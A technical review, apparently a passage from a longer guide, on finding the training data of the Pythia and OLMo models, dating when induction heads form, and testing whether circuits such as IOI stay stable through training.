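The easiest mistake is to include batch 2,000, which the model had not yet been trained on. The rule also depends on each row having 2,049 tokens. One user in the same discussion found rows of 2,050, so it is worth checking the array's dimensions before relying on any row number.

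The windows ignore document boundaries, and attention heads can attend across them. A repeated name may therefore first occur in an unrelated document, and the repetition still forms the A B ... A pattern that induction heads respond to. Schoelkopf and the README both describe a special token between documents, but several users searched the files and found none. Lesci, who had checked a sample of 100,000, later concluded that the Pythia runs had used no such token, so researchers can't split a window into documents by searching for it. The files also don't record which of the Pile's 22 sources a passage came from, so checking a claim such as "this batch had more code" requires classifying the text again.

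Counting tokens in the prepared files can also improve the tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counted the tokens in the standard corpus and found that 214 of the tokenizer's 50,277 entries never appeared in training. A prefix-matching test that draws random tokens from the whole vocabulary will occasionally include these entries. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* used a narrower range, from entry 100 up to 10,000.

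Separate index files give the order of the training data for the PolyPythias runs. EleutherAI's *pile preshuffled seeds* has three for each of ten seeds, which record the order of the documents, where each window starts and the order of the windows. Using the original run's order for another seed would give plausible text that the model was trained on at a different point in training.

### When the documented corpus is wrong

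Even a correct lookup returns the wrong text if the publisher names the wrong corpus. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a probable case of this while developing a test for whether one model derives from another. The test relies on models remembering text slightly better when they saw it more recently in training. For a sample of training passages, the team measures the correlation between the probability the model gives each passage and the passage's place in the training order. If that order was random and the model was trained independently of it, the expected correlation is zero.

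The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they are clearly detectable with enough passages. The model called pythia-2.8b-deduped follows the order of the standard Pile rather than the deduplicated Pile (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* tested which version of the Pile the model was trained on by retraining it from its step 0 checkpoint on each version and comparing the results with the published weights. In the closest attempt, the distance from the published weights was 2.36 after training on the standard Pile and 2.63 after training on the deduplicated one. Changing how the work was divided among processors affected these distances more than changing the corpus did, but the standard Pile came closer in every setup that tried both. In a control test with the 70M deduplicated model, the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected.

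The author calls this evidence "convincing but not conclusive". Together with the order test, which doesn't depend on reproducing the training hardware, it is reason enough not to use the 2.8B pair to measure the effect of deduplication.

The order test can also help confirm that a published data order belongs to a model. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for standard Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo when testing fine-tuned versions. The test supports the order as a whole but provides little evidence about any single batch. Retraining hasn't settled which text was in a given batch either, because the 70M experiment came equally close to the published step 128 weights whether or not it shuffled the prepared windows again. Conclusions about thousands of steps are therefore safer than conclusions about one batch.

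### Do the same for OLMo

Looking up training text takes one more stage for OLMo than for Pythia. Pythia's prepared files contain the text in training order, whereas OLMo's order file lists only window numbers in the order that training used them. Ai2's code repository has instructions for using this file. The researcher multiplies the training step by the number of windows in a batch, reads the window numbers at that place in the list, and fetches those windows from the tokenised files named in the run's configuration. OLMo 2 1B uses batches of 512 windows of 4,096 tokens, so batches 1,000 to 1,999 correspond to entries 512,000 to 1,023,999, which point to windows scattered across the corpus.

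The files named in the configuration have to be the right ones, in the right order. Kuditipudi and colleagues thank two people for helping to reconstruct OLMo's training data, including Pete Walsh, a lead author of OLMo 2, which suggests that the reconstruction is harder than it looks from the instructions. The order test gave very small p-values for all three OLMo generations they examined, so the reconstruction works.

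OLMo's corpus names are easy to confuse. Kuditipudi and colleagues match the original OLMo models to Dolma v1.5, the April and July 2024 versions to Dolma v1.7, and the November 2024 OLMo 2 models to a different collection, OLMo-Mix. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* instead says the July 2024 OLMo 1B was trained on DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages. Dolma v1.7 is better supported, because Kuditipudi and colleagues reconstructed the training order. The discrepancy affects the conclusions of *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, which treats OLMo and OLMoE as models with the same corpus and different architectures. If only OLMoE's text came mainly from DCLM, the two models differ in both corpus and architecture.

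Substituting a related corpus can be reasonable if the study acknowledges it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), on the origins of models' statements about themselves, counted phrases in Dolma v1.7 as a stand-in for OLMo 2's mixture. It argues that a 10% error wouldn't matter when the rates it compares differ by four orders of magnitude, but the same error could invalidate a study of whether a feature appears after 1,000 or 1,100 examples.

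*SwaFlow* (2026), a newer suite, avoids most of this work. It trains on one fixed revision of Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 corpus, and computes the data order from a seed, so it needs no separate order file. The released code can list the documents used to train any checkpoint and check that the rebuilt order matches what the training program read. But its models are of a different type, so they can't replace Pythia or OLMo for re-testing existing claims.

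### Search, access and storage

A researcher needs an index of the corpus to find out how often a phrase occurs. Infini-gram, a search tool for very large text collections, sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the tool can count them without reading the rest. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 built on infini-gram, takes a model's answer and finds long passages in the training data that match it word for word. A match shows that the passage was available to the model, but not that it caused the answer.

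Both tools normally search a whole corpus, so their counts include text that the model saw only after the checkpoint being studied. A phrase that occurs 10,000 times in the corpus may have occurred only 50 times before that checkpoint. Kuditipudi and colleagues avoided this problem by building an index for Pythia that links each sequence of tokens to the training batches containing it. The index covered a sample of the first 100,000 batches and took up 1.4 terabytes.

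| What to store | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia text between steps 1,000 and 2,000 | About 4.2 GB | Examining one interval |
| Order files for ten Pythia seeds | 32.1 GB | Lookups in PolyPythias, together with the tokenised text |
| Standard Pile, tokenised and shuffled | About 600 GB | Lookups at any step |
| The Pile as documents | 825 GiB | Searching by document or source |
| Index of Pythia text by batch | 1.4 TB | Counting what a model had read by a given step |
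| OLMo 2's 3.9 trillion tokens | About 16 TB, at four bytes each | Lookups at any step |

EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled* comes in files of 30 GB. The batch viewer requires merging them, which temporarily takes up enough disk space for a second copy. A small group studying one early interval can avoid this by reading the relevant rows directly from the first file, which covers roughly the first 7,000 steps.

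Access to the Pile's documents is less reliable than access to its tokenised version. EleutherAI's model cards direct readers to an official website or a community mirror, but in 2023 the original host removed Books3, the part of the Pile made up of pirated books, after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Some later copies leave out the copyrighted sources, so counts made on them will be too low for Pythia's training data.

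The tokenised files are on Hugging Face, and converting them back to text also restores the books. EleutherAI's Apache 2.0 licence covers the models and code but gives no rights to the authors' text. Ai2 distributes Dolma under the ODC-By licence, which allows reuse of the collection with attribution, but the copyright in each page stays with its owner. Publishing row numbers and commits instead of passages lets others repeat a lookup without redistributing anyone's text.

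## Dating when induction heads form

Published dates for when induction heads form in the Pythia models range from about 0.8 billion to about 6 billion tokens. All current Pythia models train on the same number of tokens per step, so most of the spread must come from the studies' different measures, thresholds and checkpoints. Most of the results are consistent once these differences are taken into account. In Pythia 1B, the induction head that ends up strongest begins to depart from its baseline between steps 256 and 512, and the model has at least one strong induction head by step 1,000, at 2.1 billion tokens.

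### What the measures record

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested attention heads on a sequence of $n = 50$ random tokens followed by an exact copy. If $a_h(i,j)$ is the share of its attention that head $h$ gives to position $j$ while processing position $i$, the prefix-matching score is

$$\mathrm{PM}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_h(i,\; i-n+1).$$

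The token at position $i$ in the copy first occurred at $i-n$, so position $i-n+1$ holds the token that followed it. A head that always attends to that position scores 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.01.

Attention shows where a head looks but not what it does with what it finds. Logit attribution measures the effect on the prediction. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before it converts the scores into probabilities. A head's direct contribution to the logits is

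$$c_h = (z_h W_O)\,U,$$

where $z_h$ is the head's output, $W_O$ is the matrix that writes it into the model's running state, and $U$ is the matrix that turns that state into logits. The result has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Aoyama and colleagues centre these entries, keep the positive ones, and compare the boost to the correct token with the boosts to the other tokens in the test sequence. The measure misses anything that later layers do with the head's output.

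Associative recall tests the whole model. Its accuracy is the share of tokens in the copy that the model ranks first:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{x}_i = x_i\right],$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's top prediction for position $i$ and $x_i$ is the token that actually comes there. If the correct token climbs from last place to second, accuracy stays at zero, so Aoyama and colleagues also recorded its average rank. In an example run, the prefix-matching score, logit attribution and average rank all changed at about the same time, and accuracy rose slightly later. Accuracy alone could also mislead: it suggested that a model trained with batches of 512 sequences had failed to learn the task, although the correct token's rank had improved abruptly.

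The fourth measure, selectivity, comes from Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, the methods paper behind *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B occurs once and A returns later. Selectivity compares a head's attention to B with an even spread:

$$s(h) = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context and $k$ is the number of target positions. With $T = 256$ and $k = 1$, a selectivity of 50 means that the head gives B about 20% of its attention.

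By this formula, selectivity can't exceed 255, but the two papers report 585 for one head's attention to the first token and more than a million for some previous-token heads. The code must therefore divide by something smaller, perhaps the attention the head actually paid to other positions. Readers can compare selectivity values with one another but can't safely convert them to prefix-matching scores.

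### Turning a curve into a date

There are several ways to read an onset from a curve of measurements across checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to the prefix-matching curve, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau, and take the bend between the first two as the onset. This bend can fall between two checkpoints, which may make the date look more precise than the data allow.

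The other common method is to take the first checkpoint where the score exceeds a threshold. A threshold well above the noise gives a later date than the bend, because the score takes time to rise. Some studies instead use the steepest point of the curve, which usually falls between those two dates.

Head 4 in layer 4 of Pythia 1B, which has the highest induction selectivity in the finished model, shows how much the threshold matters. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* gives these values for it:

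| Step | Tokens | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13B | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54B | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07B | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.29B | 171.8 |
| 10,000 | 20.97B | 150.7 |
| 143,000 | 299.89B | 181.6 |

In the same measurements of the same head, the onset is at step 512 with a threshold of 2. With the paper's threshold of 50, it is at step 3,000, after about six times as many tokens.

A threshold of about 2 has some justification. The paper also measured selectivity for a randomly chosen position instead of the true target, 500 times at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. The 99th percentile of the random results stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, so a single noise threshold works for all five checkpoints. The maximum is a poor guide because it ranged from 7 to 768, and the paper attributes the large values to a few heads that happened to favour the randomly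 chosen position.

Xu chose the threshold of 50 to pick out the important heads in a finished model. The choice was first made on Pythia 410M, where removing every head above 50 reduced accuracy on the induction test to zero. In later tests, removing the heads above 50 caused 94% of the possible loss of accuracy in Pythia 1B and 95% in OLMo 1B. These results are reasonable support for using the threshold this way, but they rest on little data, because Pythia 1B completed only 4.05% of the test sequences correctly before any removal, and OLMo 1B only 1%, or about 20 of 2,000. They don't show that 50 is a good threshold for detecting when a head begins to form.

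### Why studies of Pythia disagree

Olsson and colleagues reported a main window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to Pythia steps 1,192 to 2,384 and contains only the checkpoint at step 2,000. Their range for the small models, 1 to 3 billion tokens, corresponds to steps 477 to 1,431 and contains the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used all 154 checkpoints of models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that induction heads emerged in most of these models soon after 2 billion tokens. The step 1,000 checkpoint falls at 2.097 billion tokens, so the reported timing may reflect only the first checkpoint at which the heads were clearly visible.

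Tigges and colleagues' curve covers only the heads in the circuit for one task. At each checkpoint, they looked for the circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, and added up the induction scores of its heads. They caution that circuits found before a model can do the task are generally not meaningful. An induction head that formed before the model could compare years might therefore be missing from the early part of the curve, which would make induction heads seem to form later than they did.

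Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed seven Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile. They averaged each head's prefix-matching score over 1,000 random sequences, then took the mean of the top 2% of heads at each of eight checkpoints. This mean rose at around step 1,000 in every model, which agrees with Tigges and colleagues' result once both are in the same units. The date is approximate because there are only eight checkpoints across all of training. The top 2% also ranges from about one head in the 70M model to two or three in the 1B and 20 in the 6.9B.

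*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* gives the latest date, about 6 billion tokens for Pythia 1B, which is when at least three heads had a selectivity of 50 or more. The study's main checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 3,000, so the model could have crossed this threshold at any point in those 5.2 billion tokens. The paper says that finer checkpoints would be needed to separate events in this interval. EleutherAI had already released two, at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

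The paper used one of them, step 1,000, to measure the noise level. Twenty of the model's 128 heads were above that level, and the strongest had a selectivity of 125, two and a half times the threshold. At least one head had therefore passed the threshold by 2.1 billion tokens, about a third of the headline figure of 6 billion. The third head may still have passed later, in which case 6 billion would be right for three heads but misleading as a date for the first.

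Another table in the paper implies that one of the three heads in the final circuit had already passed the threshold at 0.5 billion tokens (step 256), but the discussion of head turnover puts the first crossing at about 6 billion. If the table is correct, at least one head formed earlier than any of the other Pythia measurements suggest. Running the test on every head at step 256 would show which is right.

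| Source | Pythia models | What counts as onset | Reported date | What the checkpoints support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | Six, 70M to 6.9B | Bend in the prefix-matching curve | About 0.8B tokens, from their formula | Between steps 256 and 512 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Seven, 70M to 6.9B | Rise in the mean score of the top 2% of heads | About step 1,000 (2.1B) | An approximate date, from eight checkpoints |
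| Tigges and colleagues | Five, 70M to 2.8B | Rise in the summed score of heads in one task's circuit | Soon after 2B | Probably visible by step 1,000 or 2,000 |
| *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, main checkpoints | 1B | Three heads at 50 times baseline | About 6B | After step 512 and by step 3,000 |
| *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, noise test | 1B | One head at 50 times baseline | Not given as a date | By step 1,000 (2.1B) |

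The gap between steps 512 and 3,000 also affects a claim about an early sign of induction heads. Xu measures how varied a head's output is across the test sequences with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the table of outputs, with one row for each sequence. The ratio is 1 if the outputs all lie along one direction, and it grows as they spread over more directions. For the head in the table of selectivities, it rose from 2.6 at step 64 to 27.4 at step 256, while induction selectivity was still below 1.

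*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that the rise in the head's participation ratio came about 12 times earlier, in tokens, than its induction behaviour (0.54 billion versus 6.29 billion). But the head could have crossed the induction threshold at any point after 1.07 billion tokens, so the lead may be as small as a factor of two. The participation ratio also rises in heads that go on to do something else, so it isn't specific to induction.

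Anyone repeating the measurement can avoid most of these problems by scoring every head at steps 128, 256, 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. The result should be an interval, from the last checkpoint below the threshold to the first one above it. Reporting one interval for a low threshold and another for a high one would distinguish when scores start to rise from when a strong head appears.

### Predicting the date from batch and context size

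Aoyama and colleagues wanted to know whether they could predict, before training, when induction heads would form. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size (sequences per update) from 4 to 512 and the context size (tokens per sequence) from 4 to 2,048. They saved 30 checkpoints per run, at most a million tokens apart at the start and 100 million apart after the first 100 million tokens.

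Induction heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. The team fitted a formula to 35 models in which they did form, 29 of its own and six from Pythia:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Here $U$ is the number of updates before onset, $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context size. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, but each update uses twice as much text, so the number of tokens rises by about 55%. Doubling the context size reduces the number of updates by 35% and raises the number of tokens by 30%. Two models with the same architecture and training text can therefore form induction heads after quite different numbers of tokens, just because one uses larger batches.

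For Pythia, which was trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.82 billion tokens. The less rounded coefficients in the paper's appendix give 409. The appendix's separate fits for the other three measures give 425 updates for logit attribution, 451 for recall accuracy and 324 for average rank. All of these lie between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, so if the method for finding the bend stays the same, the choice among the four measures makes little difference to the date.

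The paper plots the onsets observed in the six Pythia models but doesn't list them. As a rough comparison, a straight line through the strongest selectivities for Pythia 1B at steps 512 and 1,000 reaches zero at about step 500, or 1.04 billion tokens. This is a little later than the formula predicts, but much closer to the prediction than to 6 billion. The estimate depends on two points that may come from different heads.

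The formula may predict a slightly early onset for Pythia because batch size matters less when batches are large. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the average onset across three seeds fell from about 970 updates at a batch size of 128 to about 810 at 512, a drop of 16% where the formula predicts 40%. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that beyond some batch size, extra sequences no longer improve the direction of each update, so the number of updates needed stops falling.

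The predicted and observed dates, both in tokens, have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy because both dates include the tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so they would rise together even if the formula predicted the number of updates poorly. A better test is to fit the formula to 28 models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, which is still a good result for a formula with two inputs.

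The onset was also stable across random seeds. The team trained six combinations of batch and context size three times each, and the standard deviation of the onset was at most about 16%. These models were all small, so the result doesn't show how much the onset would vary between repeated runs of a billion-parameter Pythia or OLMo model.

Aoyama and colleagues conclude that when induction heads form doesn't depend on model size, because adding size to the formula didn't improve it. But the data are also consistent with a moderate effect. Within the 95% confidence interval, a 6.9B model could form its heads anywhere from about 45% earlier to 78% later than a 70M one. The data rule out a large effect, such as a tenfold delay between the smallest and largest models they examined.

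The formula has no term for the learning rate, and the team trained all its own models with the same peak rate and a short warm-up. Anthropic's small models provide a test on a different training setup. Judging by their snapshots, they appear to have been trained on about a million tokens per update. At that batch size, the formula predicts an onset between roughly 0.4 and 0.75 billion tokens for any context size from 512 to 8,192. The change that Olsson and colleagues saw in these models began at about 1 billion, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of about two for models outside the set used to fit it. Anthropic's much longer warm-up may explain the delay.

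### What kind of text makes the heads form

An induction head is useful only if pairs of tokens repeat in the training text. Aoyama and colleagues measured two properties of this repetition. Frequency is the proportion of tokens that have already appeared in the same context. Reliability is the proportion of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the last F. The reliability is therefore two out of four, or 0.5.

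The team trained 60 small models on artificial text with chosen values of each. The text followed the token-pair statistics of real English, but an algorithm controlled the repetition in the second half of each sequence. Reliability turned out to be more important than frequency. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, induction heads formed. With the values swapped, they didn't, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. The fitted boundary, at which the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5, is

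$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

When repeats are common but rarely predict the next token, copying usually gives the wrong token, so a model gains little from learning to copy. This explanation goes slightly beyond the experiment, which shows where heads form but not why.

Repetition alone did not produce induction heads in another experiment, which used text generated from nine artificial sources. The sources differed in whether each token influenced the next, whether tokens fell into categories, and how unequal token frequencies were. When tokens had no influence on their successors, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with the frequency and reliability of repetition both at 0.9. Some of these models still did well on logit attribution and recall, so they may have learned to copy by a different mechanism, which a study relying only on prefix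 matching would miss. Near the boundary, at a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when tokens influenced their successors, fell into categories, and had the very unequal frequencies typical of natural language.

The most useful experiment for dating used natural text. The team kept batch size and context size fixed and changed the proportion of training sequences that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no statistically significant effect on the onset of the rise. The estimated correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64, so more repetition may make the rise start somewhat earlier, but there were too few runs to confirm this.

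This difference matters when comparing models trained on different corpora. If two heads start to form at the same time but one strengthens more slowly, the fitted bend dates them the same, while a high threshold dates the slower head later. The Pile is more repetitive than Dolma, which was used to train the early OLMo models. In 2,048-token stretches under GPT-2's tokenizer, the Pile has a frequency of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.56, compared with 0.61 and 0.32 for Dolma. On this evidence, a threshold should give later dates for OLMo than for Pythia even if the heads begin to form together.

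### Why OLMo probably starts too late

Aoyama and colleagues left OLMo out because its first trained checkpoint was at 4 billion tokens, and they expected the heads to have formed by then. Some OLMo models now have earlier checkpoints, but most of these still look too late. For OLMo 2 1B, the formula gives an onset at about 330 updates, or 0.7 billion tokens. The first trained checkpoint is at 2.1 billion tokens, so the rise would begin after it only if the formula's estimate were too low by a factor of three.

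The July 2024 OLMo 1B has the same problem. For OLMoE, the predicted onset is a little over 1 billion tokens, long before its first checkpoint at 20 billion. OLMo 2 7B may be an exception because it has a checkpoint at about 1 billion tokens. If it uses the same context size as the 1B model, its predicted onset is 1.1 billion, so its induction heads may be just beginning to form at that checkpoint.

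These predictions are less certain for long contexts. Aoyama and colleagues found signs that increasing the context size can eventually make induction heads form later instead of earlier. They suggest that the right earlier token becomes harder to find when there are more tokens to search, but they did not establish whether the reversal is systematic.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports much later dates, with three heads above the threshold at 23 billion tokens in OLMo 1B and at the first checkpoint in OLMoE. The OLMo 1B date needs more explanation, because fewer than three heads were above the threshold at the study's earlier checkpoints, at 2 and 10 billion tokens.

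The requirement for three heads largely explains this. By this definition, OLMo has only three strong induction heads at the end of training, so the date marks when it reached its final number. The first head came earlier, but the paper is inconsistent about when. Its table of recovered heads implies that one of the final three had passed the threshold at 2 billion tokens, while its discussion of turnover puts the first head at about 10 billion. If the table is right, OLMo's first checkpoint already contained a strong induction head, as the formula suggests.

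OLMo 1B also has fewer heads with any induction behaviour. Xu found that 4.7% of the heads in the finished model (about 12 of 256) were above the noise level, compared with 25.8% in Pythia 1B (about 33 of 128). With so few candidates in OLMo, a rule that requires three strong heads would date induction later there even if the first head had formed at the same point in both models.

The less repetitive training text may also have contributed by slowing the heads' rise to the threshold. But the two models also differ in architecture, learning rate and tokenizer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the corpus. The 23-billion-token date is therefore weak evidence that induction begins later in OLMo. Running the prefix-matching test on every head at the 2-billion-token checkpoint would be a more direct check, since high scores there would show that induction had already begun.

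### Whether the date marks the start of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning by comparing a model's loss early and late in a text. Yin and Steinhardt call this measure the token-loss difference, to distinguish it from few-shot learning, the more common meaning of in-context learning. In a few-shot test, the prompt gives several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model must complete a new one. Few-shot learning may depend on different heads from those that lower the loss later in a text.

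Their main alternative to the induction head is the function-vector head, whose output carries a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt first recorded each head's average output, $\bar{a}_h$, on ordinary prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. The function-vector score is the resulting improvement in the model's output for the correct answer $y$:

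$$S_{FV}(h) = f(\tilde{p} \mid h := \bar{a}_h)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y],$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. A high score means that the head alone can restore some of the missing information about the task.

In the Pythia models, these heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, long after the induction heads. Their scores then rose gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, near step 1,000, and kept rising throughout training. In Anthropic's models, by contrast, the token-loss difference stayed roughly constant after the phase change. Induction heads therefore form at about the time both kinds of in-context learning begin, but most of the later growth in few-shot accuracy needs another explanation.

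Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads the finished models depend on, using 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models.

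Some heads score highly on both measures, which complicates the comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and sparing the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

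By contrast, removing induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. This supports the original claim for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, at least in medium-sized models, but it doesn't support extending the claim to few-shot learning in large ones.

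Induction heads may still help few-shot learning develop. Many heads that ended training with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Heads that ended training as induction heads never had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that models first learn induction, a simpler copying mechanism, and then build the more useful function-vector mechanism from it.

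They also consider that these heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They think this is less likely because removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still does substantial damage. However, their preferred explanation doesn't account for some function-vector heads, which did not have high induction scores at any checkpoint.

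Ablating heads in a finished model can't show what they did when they first formed. Olsson and colleagues said that their case was stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change while the in-context learning score stayed the same. Removing induction heads from Pythia at steps 1,000 and 2,000, before the function-vector heads appear, would test whether the first gains in few-shot accuracy depended on induction heads. Researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training to find out whether function-vector heads need them to develop, an experiment that Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work.

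## Testing whether a circuit stays the same after it forms

A circuit that forms after 2 billion tokens may not be the one the model uses after 300 billion. Whether it has stayed the same depends on what one follows through training:

- The behaviour is what the model does, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- The algorithm is the sequence of operations behind the behaviour. Here, the model registers that "John" appears twice, directs attention away from it, and copies the other name.
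- The heads are the particular components that carry out each operation.

During training, a model can keep a behaviour while the algorithm behind it changes, or keep the algorithm while the heads that implement it change. A monitoring tool that reads particular heads stops working if the function of those heads changes. Someone who studies a finished small model to understand one still in training only needs the algorithm to stay the same.

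### A stable algorithm in changing heads

Tigges and colleagues tracked behaviour, the algorithms behind it and the attention heads involved through the Pythia suite. They measured behaviour in seven model sizes from 70M to 12B, but looked for circuits only in the five up to 2.8B because the two largest would have needed too much compute. They used four tasks that even small models can learn.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct preference | Prompts |
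|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Numbers above 32 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | 200 |

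Each prompt had a corrupted version that pushed the model towards a wrong answer. For IOI, this version replaced the second "John" with "Mary". An edge is a connection that carries the output of one head or MLP to another. A set of edges counts as a circuit if the model still does the task when every edge outside the set carries the value it has on the corrupted prompt.

The team had to find 3,080 circuits, covering 154 checkpoints of each of five models on four tasks, so testing edges one at a time would have been too slow. They instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses gradients to estimate how much corrupting each edge would change the loss. The compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of edges. The team ranked the edges by this estimate and searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

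Behaviour was the most stable of the three. Once a model began to learn a task, its score rarely fell by much. The only marked decline came late in training, when the 70M model got worse at subject-verb agreement.

The heads were much less stable. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 (L4H6, counting both from zero) became a name-mover head, which attends to a name and copies it, after about 4 billion tokens. It abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. L5H9 was the main successor head, which raises the probability of "12" after "11", but it lost this role near the end of training, just as L11H0 took it on. The model's scores held steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which some heads compensate for the loss of others, may have helped keep the scores steady, but they didn't test this.

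They checked the algorithm only for IOI. In the finished models it has three stages:

1. Induction heads, and in most sizes duplicate-token heads, register that "John" has appeared before. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to its earlier occurrence.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct the name-movers' attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

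For each stage, the team calculated how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected types:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in K} |e_h|}{\sum_{h \in H} |e_h|}$$

Here $e_h$ is the effect of head $h$ on the next stage, $H$ is the set of all heads that could affect that stage, and $K$ is the set of heads that passed a test for one of the expected types. Because the team classified the heads again at each checkpoint, the share can stay high even if the heads in $K$ change. The share was generally above 50% in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, and above 70% for the final stage, and it did not shift dramatically over training.

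This is good evidence that the main operations persist, but others could still change. With a share of 50%, half of the effect comes from heads the team couldn't classify, and their operations could change without lowering the score. The scores also barely cover the paper's two clearest examples of heads changing roles. The plotted scores begin somewhere between 20 and 30 billion tokens, about when L4H6 stopped being a name-mover. The other example, the exchange between L5H9 and L11H0, concerns greater-than, for which the team calculated no such scores.

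The team also compared whole circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Circuits in the larger models were more stable by this measure. The gendered-pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training. Circuits generally grew more similar to the final one as training went on, but components entered and left throughout. Some of this movement may be noise, because a component near the cut-off can enter or leave when its estimated importance changes slightly. Finding the circuit twice at the same checkpoint, with different prompts each time, would show how much of the movement is noise.

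The study covers one model family, one training run per size and four simple tasks. It used 70 prompts to find the IOI circuits and reports that larger sets did not give significantly better results. Under the 80% rule, circuits found before a model can do the task mean little, because a model that gives both names the same probability, or gives the wrong name a higher one, has no correct performance to preserve.

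### Turnover among induction heads

Tracing a finished model's induction heads back through training misses any that formed early and later disappeared. Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* avoids this by testing every head independently at each sampled checkpoint. The early circuit consists of the heads that passed the selectivity threshold of 50 at the first checkpoint where any head did. Its Jaccard similarity to the final circuit was 0.33 in both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

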